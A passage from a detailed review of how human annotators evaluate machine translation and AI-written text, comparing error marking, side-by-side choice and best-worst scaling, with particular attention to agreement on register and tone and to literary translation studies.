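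More consistent marking also improved agreement between annotators only slightly. In Chinese, the share of errors marked in both translations more than doubled, but alpha rose by only 0.033. An annotator can mark two translations consistently and still disagree with other annotators about what counts as an error.

If shared errors matter, paired marking should help most when two translations share a lot of wording. The published breakdown fits this loosely. For the pairs with the least shared wording, paired marking raised alpha by 0.07 in German and not at all in Chinese. For the two best systems, whose translations were more alike, it raised alpha by 0.15 in German and 0.08 in Chinese. Each group contains only one or two pairs of systems, so the evidence is weak.

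The researchers suggest that paired marking produced more agreement than plain choice because choosing without marks forces people to weigh accuracy, style and everything else in their heads, and that this strain may lead them to favour longer texts. If so, plain choice should fall further behind as segments get longer. It does in German, where it trails by about 0.05 for the shortest third of segments and 0.12 for the longest, but not in Chinese, where it trails by 0.02 for the shortest third and leads by 0.04 for the longest.

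### Ties and cost

The published tie rates, which seem to rest on the three annotators' average scores, were lowest for single marking.

| Share of pairs tied | Single marking | Paired marking | Plain choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English | 7.4% | 16.6% | 18.6% |
| English–German | 6.9% | 11.5% | 16.2% |

Song and colleagues infer that single marking creates false differences between equally good translations. Some of these differences come from their scoring rule, under which one misplaced comma breaks a tie. If they had treated gaps of less than a point as ties, single marking would have produced more ties, and its alpha might have changed. More ties also wouldn't prove better judgment, since nobody knows which segments were equally good.

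In their own significance tests, plain choice separated eight of the ten pairs of systems at the usual 5% level, while single and paired marking each separated six. Some of the extra differences may be wrong, but the result is evidence against their further argument that plain choice is too coarse to detect subtle differences in quality.

Plain choice was cheaper as well. The researchers estimate that it costs about a third less than single marking, though they give no timings. Three annotators could then choose for the price of two who mark errors. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k judges from the reliability r of one:

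Reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With the alphas above as r, two annotators who mark errors in one output at a time would together reach 0.36 in Chinese and 0.38 in German, and three who choose between outputs would reach about 0.48 and 0.49. The formula fits three-way verdicts only roughly, but it shows that a modest saving can matter more than a difference of 0.02 in alpha. Research on school exams supports this reasoning. In *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, Benton and Gallacher compared the two approaches on English essays and concluded that the number of judgments could explain any advantage of comparative judgment.

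People may also choose quickly because they take shortcuts. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prompted a model to produce legal work at three levels of quality, then had 51 lawyers judge it. The lawyers scored each answer against a detailed list of criteria for some tasks and chose between two answers for others. Their choices matched the intended order in 66.9% of comparisons, and their scores did in 54.2%. The median time was 1.9 minutes for a choice and 4.7 minutes for a score.

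However, the better answers were usually longer. In 300 further comparisons, Yang and colleagues made the lower-quality answer the longer one, and estimated that about two-thirds of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. Without that share, side-by-side choice would match the intended order in only about 56% of comparisons. Longer legal answers may be better, so this is not necessarily a bias. In the bank's case, adding a condolence makes a reply longer, so a rater who prefers long replies could appear to prefer warm ones.

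### Revising earlier marks

*MQM Re-Annotation*, a 2025 study by Riley and others at Google, tested whether a second reading would reveal errors that annotators missed on the first, using news translations from the same WMT campaign. Three professional translators first marked each text separately. One then revised their own marks, while the other two revised each other's, without knowing whose marks they had received.

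| Share of the earlier marks | Revising one's own | Revising another annotator's |
|---|---|---|
| Kept unchanged | 81–83% | 62–67% |
| Changed | 6–8% | 12–13% |
| Deleted | 10–11% | 21–25% |
| New marks added | 30–41% | 55–59% |

When revising, annotators added far more marks than they deleted, even to their own work, so the first pass had missed many errors. The extra marks weren't necessarily an improvement, and the researchers had no list of true errors to check against, so they tested whether revision made separate groups of people agree more.

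Suppose Anna revises her own marks, while Ben revises Carla's. Anna has seen nothing by Ben or Carla, so copying can't explain it if her final marks resemble Ben's more closely than their first attempts did. The researchers measured how often two such sets of marks ranked a pair of translations the same way. When both sets had been revised, this rose from about 53% to 57% in Chinese and from about 57% to 65% in German. Overlap between the highlighted characters, measured by F1, rose from about 0.31 to 0.37 in Chinese and from about 0.34 to 0.39 in German.

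Some of the gain in overlap may be due to chance, because revision increased the number of marks by roughly a fifth to a third, and two people who highlight more text are more likely to highlight the same words. The improvement in ranking is better evidence of a benefit, although the paper gives no confidence intervals. Ben's final marks also combine two people's work. When Anna revised her own marks and the researchers compared them with an unrevised set, agreement on ranking rose by only one to four percentage points, so much of the benefit probably comes from the second person.

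If Ben revises Carla's marks, their agreement afterwards isn't independent, because he started from her answers. To test how readily annotators accept existing marks, the researchers planted false ones. Each labelled a word or two as a major error where none of the three original annotators had marked anything. On average, annotators left 13% of these unchanged in Chinese and 25% in German, where one annotator kept 79%. A bank that has one annotator review another's work should therefore measure agreement before the review, or between teams that haven't seen each other's marks.

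Annotators might leave a colleague's false marks in place even more often when the marks concern tone. An annotator who knows the rule can reject a supposed grammatical error, but may be more willing to accept a colleague's view that "we were very sorry to hear" sounds insincere.

### What would have to hold for tone

Both Google studies used professional translators and news, where a misjudged attitude towards the reader is seldom the main problem. The style entries in Song and colleagues' error list cover only awkward wording, poor sentence structure and obscure vocabulary, so an annotator could not have marked "Great news" as insensitive in tone. The results could apply to a bank only if its error list included such faults and its brief told every annotator who the reader is.

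The advantage of paired marking would also have to hold when two texts share little wording. Two chatbots may express a condolence in different sentences, with no common phrase for an annotator to mark consistently. Paired marking brought no gain for the Chinese pairs with the least shared wording, which suggests that this is an obstacle.

The comparison also must not distort annotators' judgment. In Zouhar and colleagues' study, a translation's score fell by only about half a point out of 100 when a stronger one appeared beside it. Ratings of tone may shift more, since a plain "We are sorry for your loss" could seem cold next to three sentences of sympathy. Annotators may find tone hard to judge in any case. Those who rated four translations side by side for *Evaluating Optimal Reference Translations* (2023) said pragmatics and overall quality were the hardest to assess and spelling the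 easiest.

WMT's 2026 campaign might have been a better test, because it planned to combine side-by-side marking with instructions about formality. But *In the Blind* (2026) reports that the published data contain 561,481 marked errors with a severity but no error type, so nobody can tell which are register errors. The 2023 annotations do include error types, but Almaghout and colleagues found zero agreement on register errors in them.

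## Apple's 2026 study of agreement on register errors

Almaghout and colleagues at Apple wanted to know whether language models could replace the people who annotate translations. For comparison, they measured how well the human annotators agreed on each type of error, including register.

The study used two sets of MQM annotations. The WMT set comes from the 2023 campaign and covers English–German and Chinese–English, with three rounds of annotation for every segment. Apple's own set covers 70 language pairs, with two rounds. Its texts are web page passages, typically about 140 words long, translated by people and various machine systems. A supplier recruited annotators with native-level command of the target language, trained them, and gave each segment to a different person in each round.

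The table shows span F1 between human annotators. For a given error type, overlapping marks match only if they also have the same label.

| | WMT set | Apple's set |
|---|---|---|
| Any overlapping span, whatever its label | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Awkward style | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Inappropriate for context | 0.07 | – |
| Register | 0.00 | 0.05 |

Apple's taxonomy omits "inappropriate for context", a terminology error for terms that don't suit their surroundings. An F1 of 0.05 means that if two annotators each marked 20 register errors, they would have only one in common.

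### One phrase under two labels

Suppose the German translation of a letter from the bank says "Wir haben das Konto deiner Mutter geschlossen" ("We have closed your mother's account"). The bank's brief requires the formal *Ihrer* instead of *deiner*. Anna highlights "deiner" and labels it a minor register error. Ben highlights "deiner Mutter" and labels it a minor error of awkward style.

Anna and Ben found the same fault, and each deducted one point. Their spans overlap, so F1 for any overlapping span is 2 × 1 / (1 + 1), or 1.00. F1 for register is 2 × 0 / (1 + 0), or 0.00, because Ben has no register error to match Anna's. F1 for awkward style is also 0.00.

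Ben's label is easy to defend. Apple's published instructions to the language models, which it adapted from the annotators' guidelines, define register errors as "wrong grammatical register", such as pronouns that are too informal, and awkward style as "inappropriate language style despite being accurate and grammatical". "Deiner" fits both definitions. As in Google's scheme, "mum" for "mother" fits only awkward style.

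Two annotators who use the same label can also mark different numbers of errors. If the letter uses informal pronouns five times, Anna may mark all five while Ben marks only the first and assumes that the translator will correct the rest. Their F1 for register is then 2 × 1 / (5 + 1), or 0.33, although they agree about what is wrong with the letter.

### Possible reasons for the low scores

The published results don't show how often annotators gave the same span different labels. If they had located register errors in Apple's set as consistently as errors in general, and always given them the same label, register would have scored about 0.36. At that same consistency in locating them, a score of 0.05 would mean they chose the same label only about one time in seven. Annotators may instead have seldom noticed the same register errors.

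Register errors are uncommon, which makes their F1 unstable and chance matches less likely, but rarity can't fully explain the low agreement because annotators agreed better on many rarer errors. In Apple's set, seven of the ten types less common than register scored 0.13 or more, including currency formats at 0.23 and date formats at 0.25. In the WMT set, all ten rarer types scored above register, some only slightly. An annotator can check a date format against a known convention, but whether a pronoun is too informal depends on the reader.

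The narrow definition also gave many annotators little to mark. English has no separate formal pronoun for "you", and it was the target language in half of the WMT directions and in 19 of Apple's 70 pairs. English alone doesn't explain the WMT result, because if the two directions count equally, an average that rounds to 0.00 means agreement on German was at most about 0.01. In Apple's set, however, agreement in languages such as Japanese could be much higher than the average of 0.05.

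Most register errors are also minor under these instructions, which count an error as major only if it changes the meaning in a way that may confuse or mislead the reader. Annotators in the WMT set agreed less on minor errors (0.33) than on major ones (0.45), but those in Apple's set agreed more on minor errors (0.27) than on major ones (0.20), so severity is at best a partial explanation.

The lack of a brief may have mattered more. Annotators are instructed to consider the whole text, but the published instructions don't specify who its readers are. Some German websites address their visitors as *du* and others as *Sie*, so two competent annotators could reach opposite conclusions about the same page.

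Some of the annotations may have been poor. For translations from English into Hindi and Thai, the two rounds had an alpha near or below zero for overall scores, and Almaghout and colleagues suspect that one round was faulty. The results therefore show that register labels were not reproducible in these two projects, but they don't show that people are unable to recognise an unsuitable register. The language models also agreed little with human annotators on register, with an F1 of only 0.01 to 0.04.

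### Earlier results from Korean and Croatian

Park and Padó (2024) also found lower agreement on style in *Multi-Dimensional Machine Translation Evaluation*, a smaller study of Korean, which marks politeness in its verb endings. One main annotator marked errors in 1,200 English–Korean translations of news and TED talks, and two students independently marked 100 of them. The researchers used Kendall's correlation to compare the main annotator's penalties with the average of the students' penalties.

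| Error dimension | Kendall's correlation |
|---|---|
| Fluency | 0.57 |
| Accuracy | 0.54 |
| Style | 0.34 |

Park and Padó suggest that style may be more subjective than accuracy. With 100 translations, the gap between the two is probably real, though its size is uncertain. The correlation for style may also overstate the annotators' agreement. Averaging the two students' penalties removes some of their individual inconsistency, and similar penalties can count as agreement even if the annotators marked different words.

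The study provides little evidence about politeness, however. Its taxonomy follows Google's scheme, which puts register under fluency, the dimension with the highest agreement. The researchers also left out audience appropriateness because their texts had no specific audience. Their example of a style error, "The cat found itself in pursuit of the mouse", is clumsy but not impolite.

*Quantitative Fine-Grained Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems* (Klubička, Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena, 2018), a study of Croatian, defined a register error as a word with roughly the right meaning but below the standard language that the context required. This definition is closer to the problem with "mum". One system translated "woman" in "the first woman in space" as *ženska*, which the researchers compare to "broad". Two annotators marked 100 sentences from each of three translation systems.

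Klubička and colleagues measured agreement by sentence, so annotators could highlight different words and still agree. Even so, Cohen's kappa was only 0.27 for register, about half the 0.53 for mistranslation. The annotators had similar training and occasionally discussed difficult sentences, which should have helped them agree. The translation systems are obsolete, but the annotators' difficulty isn't specific to those systems.

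### Naming the form of address

Annotators agree much better when they only have to identify which form a text uses. In *CoCoA-MT*, Nădejde, Currey and colleagues (2022) tested two commercial translation systems on 300 English segments from conversations, including simulated customer support calls. For each of six target languages, two professional translators labelled every translation as formal, informal, neutral or other. "Neutral" covered wording that suits either level of formality, and "other" covered inconsistent or wrongly omitted formality markers.

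Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.91. It was highest for Hindi, at 0.96, and lowest for Japanese, at 0.82, which is still above the customary 0.8 threshold. Formality also changed the wording least in Hindi and most in Japanese. In the formal training translations, annotators had marked 33 different formality phrases in Hindi and 915 in Japanese, although the Japanese set was two and a half times as large. Hindi's choice between two pronouns is easier to label than Japanese's system of honorific verbs. Japanese also had the most translations labelled "other", at 20% or more for both systems.

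The alpha of 0.91 for four labels and the F1 of 0.05 for matching spans are on different scales, so they don't show the exact size of the gap in agreement. The tasks were also very different. The researchers had selected segments that required a choice of formality, and the translators labelled every one. An error annotator reading a long web page has to notice the pronoun, decide whether it is wrong, choose a label and highlight the right words.

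The translators labelled the form of address without judging whether it suited the reader. A brief can specify which form is suitable. If the bank requires *Sie*, a reply labelled "informal" has a register error, and two people who agree on the label will also agree on the error. The bank would still need a rule for neutral replies, which avoid addressing the customer directly. Agreement on register errors should be nearly as high as agreement on the labels, although the study didn't test this.

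Agreement is lower when people rate formality by degree. In *XFORMAL* (2021), native speakers rated rewritten sentences in Brazilian Portuguese, French and Italian. The table gives weighted kappa, which penalizes small disagreements less than large ones.

| | Brazilian Portuguese | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Preservation of meaning | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
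| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

The raters agreed more on formality than on meaning in Portuguese and Italian, but the reverse was true in French. Formality is evidently not always harder to judge than meaning, at least when everyone rates the same sentences and knows the rewrites are supposed to be formal.

Agreement is more erratic when raters have no guidance. In *Inter-rater Agreement on Sentence Formality* (2011), two raters scored sentences on a five-point scale with no instructions about what counts as formal, and alphas ranged from 0.08 to 0.58. The comparison with *XFORMAL* is loose because the texts, languages and measures differ, but it suggests that a shared definition helps raters agree.

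None of these formality tasks would detect the jubilant tone of the bank's reply to Ms Hall. A German version that began "Großartige Neuigkeiten, Frau Hall!" ("Great news, Ms Hall!") and used *Sie* throughout would correctly be labelled formal.

### A score of zero for the wrong variety

Almaghout and colleagues found much higher agreement in the English-to-Egyptian Arabic part of WMT's 2025 campaign, which used ESA. Annotators had to highlight the whole text and give it zero if it was in the wrong language or variety. An estimated 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, instead of Egyptian. Human annotators consistently gave these translations zero, and alpha exceeded 0.90 for every kind of text. The language models had the same rule but gave the translations high scores for accuracy, so alpha between them and the humans was negative.

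The researchers attribute the human agreement to this widespread fault, not to unusually good annotation. The fault could produce such a high alpha by itself. In a hypothetical example, two annotators score 100 translations, and both give zero to the same 60. Each annotator's scores for the other 40 average 80, with a standard deviation of 10, but the two sets of scores are unrelated. The average squared difference between the annotators' scores for the same translation is 80 across all 100 translations. The average squared difference between two scores drawn at random from the whole set is about 3,152. Alpha is then 1 − 80 / 3,152, or about 0.97, even though the annotators agree no better than chance on the 40 translations in the right variety. If the standard deviation were 20, alpha would still be about 0.91.

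The real annotators may have agreed well on the Egyptian translations too, but an overall alpha above 0.90 isn't enough to establish that. Reporting agreement separately for translations in the right variety would be more informative.

The explicit rule probably contributed to the agreement. Without it, one annotator might have given an accurate translation in Modern Standard Arabic 80 points for its meaning, while another gave it 20 for ignoring the request. However, no group scored the same translations without the rule, so the size of its effect is unknown. The rule depended on annotators recognising the variety, which is probably easy for a native speaker of Egyptian Arabic. The same instructions didn't produce high agreement elsewhere in the campaign, where alpha was below 0.667 for nearly all the other language pairs and kinds of text.

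The agreement came with less informative scores. On ESA's scale, a score between 0 and 5 normally means that a translation is nonsense or unrelated to the source. An accurate translation in Modern Standard Arabic scored in the same range, although many Egyptians could read it easily. If one system wrote accurate Modern Standard Arabic and another wrote it with serious mistranslations, both would score zero, and their developers couldn't tell from the scores which was better.

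A bank could adopt a similar rule and give zero to any reply that presents a death as good news. Annotators would probably agree that "Great news, Sarah!" breaks the rule, but they might disagree about "We are pleased to confirm", and the rule wouldn't apply to a cold reply at all. Replies that break the rule would also all score zero, whether or not they included a reference number. The bank would lose less information if it used the rule only to decide whether to block a reply, and recorded the reply's other faults separately.

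### Separate labels and separate scores

A more detailed taxonomy can record that a translation uses the wrong language variety without giving every such translation a score of zero. *LQM* (Magdy, Alwajih and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6,113 errors in translations between English and seven Arabic dialects, including Egyptian. Under ordinary MQM labels, 60% of the errors were mistranslations and only 31, or 0.5%, were register errors. Annotators reported that they had used "mistranslation" for many other problems, including the wrong dialect, unsuitable honorifics and sentences that changed the speaker's intention.

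The researchers' new taxonomy separates these problems into 904 uses of standard Arabic where a dialect was required, 539 uses of the wrong dialect, 104 changes in what the speaker was doing, such as asking or ordering, and 97 errors in forms of address. Only 31 errors are still classed as register mismatch, which is defined by tone and formality. The low number of register errors under MQM therefore understated how often translations were socially unsuitable.

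Two annotators independently marked 377 items with the new taxonomy. F1 for overlapping spans was 0.82, far above the 0.36 in Apple's set. Where their spans overlapped, kappa for the broad category was 0.68, while F1 for the detailed error type was 0.48. The material was easier in at least one respect, because annotators judged single sentences from television dialogue instead of 140-word passages. Magdy and colleagues don't give a separate figure for agreement on register, and 31 cases would be too few for a reliable one. Their results suggest that annotators can agree on the broad category of an error even when its exact type is uncertain. A bank could report agreement at both levels and use only the broad categories to compare chatbots.

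Annotators can also score suitability separately, without having to mark a span. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026) gave native speakers of five languages a short brief with each translation, such as a request for a casual, sarcastic message between friends. The speakers marked errors and scored the translation's meaning from 0 to 100, then gave a second score for how well it suited the brief.

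The scores for meaning and suitability had a correlation of 0.86, but they differed by more than 20 points for 12% of the translations, and for 21% of those from conversations. One Khmer translation got 100 for meaning and 50 for suitability, with the comment "Perfect translation, but the tone is too harsh".

The correlation may be high because accurate translations also tend to suit their readers, or because a general impression influenced both scores, as Hosking and colleagues suspected of crowdworkers. The published alphas for suitability range from 0.51 to 0.82, but they measure agreement between native speakers and a language model, so they don't show how well two native speakers would agree.

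## Error marking and direct comparison in literary translation

A translated novel can be accurate in every sentence and still fail its readers, because voice and style are much of why people read fiction. Fiction is therefore a harder test of error marking than news. *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?* (Zhang, Zhao and Eger, 2024) compared several ways of judging the same passages and checked how often each one picked out the published translator's version.

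The study used 188 paragraphs from classics such as *Frankenstein* and *The Metamorphosis* and from recent novels. The 2,188 translations came from published versions and nine machine systems, and covered four directions: German–English, English–German, German–Chinese and English–Chinese.

Four students, one per translation direction, marked errors in every translation with MQM and gave each one an SQM score from 0 to 6, with particular attention to style. They also used best-worst scaling to compare the human version with the strongest machine versions for 75 sampled paragraphs. Four professional translators, two of them published literary translators, gave SQM scores to a smaller sample. They also highlighted good and bad phrases without a taxonomy, which the researchers call free error annotation. None of the professionals worked on German–Chinese.

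### How best-worst scaling works

The evaluator sees a few items, usually four, and picks the best and the worst. With four items, those two answers rank five of the six pairs, all but the middle two. If each item appears in several sets, researchers can score it by subtracting the share of times it was picked as worst from the share of times it was picked as best, which gives a number between −1 and 1.

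Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, had crowdworkers judge how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were, using either best-worst scaling or a nine-point rating scale. The researchers split each method's judgments into random halves and compared the rankings from the two halves. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for the rating scale. For positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong", the correlations were 0.79 and 0.17 respectively.

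Best-worst scaling also reached a correlation of 0.95 with about 30% as many judgments, but Kiritchenko and Mohammad counted a choice among four items as one judgment, the same as a rating of one item. The extra reading is trivial when the items are single words, but an evaluator of fiction has to read four paragraphs instead of one. The high correlations also came from pooling many people's choices, whereas the literary study mostly relied on one student's choice for each paragraph.

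### Agreement between the evaluators

Zhang, Zhao and Eger measured agreement in three of the four directions because they had no second evaluator for German–Chinese. For English–Chinese, the second evaluator was a co-author.

| Method | Measure | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| MQM score | Kendall's tau | 0.493 |
| SQM score | Kendall's tau | 0.487 |
| Best-worst scaling | Cohen's kappa | 0.574 |
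| MQM, highlighted spans | Cohen's kappa | 0.369 |
| MQM, spans with the same label | Cohen's kappa | 0.249 |

Tau and kappa measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that best-worst scaling was the most reliable method. Tau measures how consistently two evaluators order translations. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.493 means that they order a random pair the same way about 75% of the time. Kappa measures how often their labels match exactly, after allowing for chance. Suppose each of four translations is labelled best, worst or neither. Two people choosing at random would agree on 37.5% of the labels, so a kappa of 0.574 means that they agree on about 73%. The two percentages aren't directly comparable either, because ordering a pair and labelling a set are different tasks.

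The sets of translations also differed. The tau figures seem to include output from weak systems, which is easy to rank below a published translation, while best-worst scaling covered only the strongest versions. On the subset that the professionals also scored, which contained only strong versions, the students' average tau for SQM fell to 0.346. Their agreement on MQM scores might also have fallen, in which case the advantage of best-worst scaling is larger than the table shows.

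### How often each method chose the published translation

The researchers mainly tested the methods for what they call adequacy, which is close to validity. They counted how often each method placed the human translation above the strongest machine translations, which came from GPT-4o, DeepL, Google Translate and, for Chinese, Qwen.

| Direction | Students, MQM | Students, SQM | Students, best-worst | Professionals, SQM |
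|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English | 60.0% | 60.0% | 66.7% | 100.0% |
| English–German | 35.0% | 60.0% | 86.7% | 83.3% |
| German–Chinese | 30.0% | 25.0% | 95.0% | – |
| English–Chinese | 45.8% | 25.0% | 80.0% | 100.0% |
| Average | 42.7% | 42.5% | 82.1% | 94.4% |

The same students recognised the published human translation about twice as often when they chose the best version as when they marked errors with MQM, so expertise can't explain the difference. MQM worked well when the machines made plenty of mistakes. Against the five weaker systems, the students' MQM scores favoured the human translation 91.0% of the time, so their inexperience isn't the whole problem with MQM.

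Some of the gap comes from ties. A student using best-worst scaling has to name one winner, but two translations can get the same score under MQM or SQM, and the researchers counted a tie as a failure. Ties were probably common, since the students found no errors in 16.6% of GPT-4o's translations and SQM has only seven levels. When the researchers combined each student's MQM and SQM scores, the result for German–English improved by up to 20 percentage points, perhaps partly because the second score broke ties in the first. The paper doesn't report how many of MQM's failures were ties and how many were higher scores for a machine translation.

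Averaging also makes MQM more reliable. Across all the passages, the human translations lost 1.3 points per sentence, GPT-4o 1.7 and Google Translate 3.1, so MQM ranked the human translators first, as every other method did. MQM might therefore give the right verdict to a publisher comparing translators over a whole book, but it would often mislead an editor judging a single paragraph.

The professionals' 94.4% is uncertain because it may come from a small sample. Their agreement with the students was measured on only 20 to 26 translations per direction, or about five paragraphs each. If the 94.4% comes from the same material, the 83.3% for English–German is five paragraphs out of six. Even so, students using the same scale in the same three directions averaged only 48.3%, a gap too large for chance alone to explain. Google's 2021 study of news translation also found that expertise made a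 large difference.

The professionals did not use MQM, so the study can't show how well experts would do with the full taxonomy. A chart in the paper appears to show that they recognised the published translation 62.8% of the time when marking errors freely. If that reading is right, they recognised it much less often this way than by giving a score, and inexperience can't explain the difference.

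### What an error count leaves out

Zhang, Zhao and Eger used an MQM formula that adds up penalties and divides the total by the number of sentences. A translation with no marked errors gets zero, the best possible score, so the formula cannot distinguish a dull sentence from a brilliant one if neither has an error.

The bank's replies to Ms Hall show the same limitation. One reply says, "We are sorry for your loss. We closed the account on 3 March. Your reference is 40718." Another says, "We are so sorry that your mother has died. You don't need to do anything else. We closed her account on 3 March, and if any letters still arrive in her name, quote 40718 and we'll stop them." An annotator might mark "we'll" as a minor register error and find nothing wrong with the first reply. The second reply then scores lower, and an error taxonomy has no category for crediting its writer with thinking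 about what a bereaved customer might worry about.

Error counts can also penalize a translator for taking a risk. The professionals told the researchers that literary translators sometimes omit something or shift the meaning slightly to improve the effect. One student marked an accuracy error where a Chinese translator had changed "griffins" to "monsters" because griffins mean little to Chinese readers. Another marked "big number" as a mistranslation of *dreister Schlager*, a German expression for a cheeky popular song. The researchers think both students were wrong. That is debatable in the first case, since "monsters" loses a detail. A brief could have specified how much adaptation the students should accept.

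A literal translation gives an annotator less to object to. The machine translations followed the original's sentence structure more closely than the human ones did, and they were more alike in vocabulary. The students could penalise stiff prose, because their taxonomy included "overly literal" and "unidiomatic" as error types. But they had to find a phrase that was wrong, and a page of slightly stiff sentences may not contain one.

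Annotators can mark merits as well as errors. One industry version of MQM has a label, Kudos, for exceptionally good solutions. Guerberof-Arenas and Toral (2022), in *Creativity in translation*, used it in a study of a Kurt Vonnegut story translated into Catalan and Dutch. They also marked the places in the English text that required invention, such as puns and metaphors, and had reviewers record whether each translation used a new solution there or reproduced the original literally. All five reviewers gave the human translation the highest creativity score and the raw machine translation the lowest.

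Annotators can also disagree about merit, however. Between them, two experienced translators identified 185 places that called for creativity, but they agreed on only 77. Kudos also needs a weight, and it is not obvious how many minor errors one thoughtful sentence should offset.

### When the human translation isn't the better one

Zhang, Zhao and Eger assume in their adequacy test that the published translation is better. They argue that professional translators know the whole book, have training and can research its background. The assumption is reasonable for most of the passages, since the machine systems date from 2024 or earlier, but it can't hold for every paragraph. If a machine's version of a paragraph were better, an evaluator who preferred it would be marked wrong. A method that always chose the human version would score 100%, even if it did so for a bad reason, such as a bias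 towards free translation.

Apart from the agreement checks, each direction also depended on a single student evaluator, so a difference between German–English and German–Chinese may be a difference between two people. The published percentages are consistent with samples of only about 15 to 25 paragraphs per direction. In German–English, where best-worst scaling led MQM by 66.7% to 60.0%, the lead is probably a single paragraph. The leads in the other three directions, which range from 34 to 65 points, are much harder to dismiss.

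### Questions from translators' practice

The following year, the same three researchers and a new colleague tried replacing the list of errors with a list of questions. For *LITRANSPROQA*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected 45 questions from textbooks, research and interviews with translators. Seven professional literary translators rated each question's importance out of 5, and the researchers dropped those that averaged below 4. They kept 25 in the end. One is whether the translation keeps the same tone and level of formality for each character or narrator. Others cover the author's voice, figurative language and the intention behind a passage.

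An evaluator can answer a question about a whole passage without identifying a faulty span, and a "yes" gives credit for something done well. Each "yes" counts as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0. The score is the average of these values, which can be weighted toward the questions that translators considered most important.

The questions come from human practice, but a language model answers them, so this is a test of an automatic method. Nobody has shown that people would agree more on these questions than on MQM labels. On most of the same literary passages, the best version of LiTransProQA placed the human translation above the strongest machine versions 41.4% of the time, compared with 26.7% for the best earlier automatic measure and 45.3% for the students' MQM marks on this slightly different selection. LiTransProQA's rate was therefore close to that of students marking errors, but only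 about half that of students who simply chose the best version.

The researchers also dropped questions to which the model nearly always gave the same answer. Two of these were whether a translation would stir similar emotions in its readers, a question the translators had rated 4.57 out of 5, and whether it preserved devices such as irony and symbolism. The model answered "maybe" to each 91% of the time. The final list therefore omits some of the qualities that error counts miss, though human evaluators might have been able to judge them.

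The results got worse, falling from 41.4% to 27.0%, when the researchers made the instructions more detailed by breaking each question into steps. They suspect that the model lacked the literary knowledge to follow the steps.

### Fifteen readers and fifteen novels

Unlike translators and students, who read as judges, a novel's intended readers read for pleasure. For *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) recruited 15 keen readers of English fiction and gave each of them the openings of two recent novels translated from French, Polish or Japanese. They read the same passage of about 8,000 words from each novel in the published translation and in an AI translation, without being told which was which. Two readers judged each novel.

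The readers first read each version straight through. At least a day later, they compared the two versions in passages of about 300 words, highlighting good and poor wording and choosing the better version of each passage. They preferred the human translation in 19 of 30 comparisons of whole excerpts, which could be due to chance. They also preferred it in 522 of 772 comparisons of passages, which is statistically significant.

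Many of the readers' comments describe effects that would be hard to record in an error count. After reading one version on its own, they praised the human translation for drawing them into the story in 12 of 30 cases and the AI translation in 5. One reader complained that in the AI version it was hard to tell who was speaking. In a Polish novel, the AI translation had "his legs refuse obedience and his eyes no longer come together in seeing". In the published version, the legs "won't do what they're told to". The reader understood both but found the second much easier and more natural. An MQM annotator could mark the first as unidiomatic, probably deducting one point, but couldn't reward the second.

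Readers sometimes preferred the AI translation. They liked its "bento containers" more than the human translator's "plastic containers", and one found a published translation so boring that their mind wandered. For one Japanese novel, *Hooked*, both readers preferred the AI version, which won 88% of the passage comparisons, so both would have failed the adequacy test.

The highlights give a rough idea of how much merit matters.

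| Highlighted words per 1,000 | Human translation | AI translation |
|---|---|---|
| Good wording | 107.8 | 68.5 |
| Poor wording | 42.9 | 100.7 |

Readers marked 39.3 more words as good and 57.8 fewer as poor in the human version, so good wording accounts for about 40% of the total difference. A count of faults alone would still have favoured the human translations overall. But readers could mark any wording they disliked as poor, without naming an error type or showing that a rule had been broken. This suggests that the narrow definition of an error may be as serious a problem for error marking as the lack of credit for good wording.

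Subtracting the number of words a reader highlighted as poor from the number highlighted as good predicted that reader's choice in 91.5% of the passages where the result wasn't a tie. This is less impressive because the same person highlighted the words and made the choice moments later. Readers may have highlighted phrases to justify a preference they had already formed.

Agreement between readers was much weaker. The two readers of a novel preferred the same version of the whole excerpt in only 6 of 15 cases, whereas they would have agreed about 54% of the time if they had chosen independently at the same overall rate. They agreed on 63.7% of passages. Ferstler and colleagues report this as an AC1 of 0.355, but a kappa-type correction for chance gives only about 0.17. Agreement rose to 79.5% where both readers thought one version was significantly better. Only 31% of the spans a reader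 highlighted overlapped with one highlighted by the other reader, and 22% overlapped with one that had the same label, good or poor.

The readers had no access to the original, so they couldn't penalise a mistranslation that read well. They also knew that a machine had produced one of the versions. They identified it correctly in only 17 of 30 cases, yet in 28 of 30 they believed the version they preferred was the human one. Either they assumed the better text was human, or their guesses about which was human influenced their preferences. Since they guessed wrong almost as often as right, such a bias could explain only a little of the preference for human translation.

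Ferstler and colleagues also scored the passages with LiTransProQA, which gave the AI translations an average of 0.996 and the human ones 0.920, the reverse of the readers' preference. However, the AI system had checked its drafts with a modified version of the same questions and revised passages that received a single "no" or more than five "maybes". A near-perfect score was therefore to be expected, regardless of how well the translations read.

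## Copy-editors marking faults in AI-written text

Annotators can also mark faults in articles and answers that a language model writes. *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (Dou, Forbes and colleagues, 2021) introduced an early scheme for this, called Scarecrow. It has ten error types, including redundancy, bad arithmetic and incoherence, but none for tone. Ten trained crowdworkers marked each paragraph of news text, because pilot tests showed that any one worker would miss many errors. For false statements that a reader could look up, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.98, yet at least two workers marked only 12% of the words that anyone marked. The researchers warned that alpha can be deceptively high for rare errors. They also calculated it for each paragraph and averaged the results, so paragraphs without marks may have counted as perfect agreement. Current models seldom make the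 errors that Scarecrow was designed to catch, such as converting £1,000 into $18,868.

### From 19 definitions to seven codes

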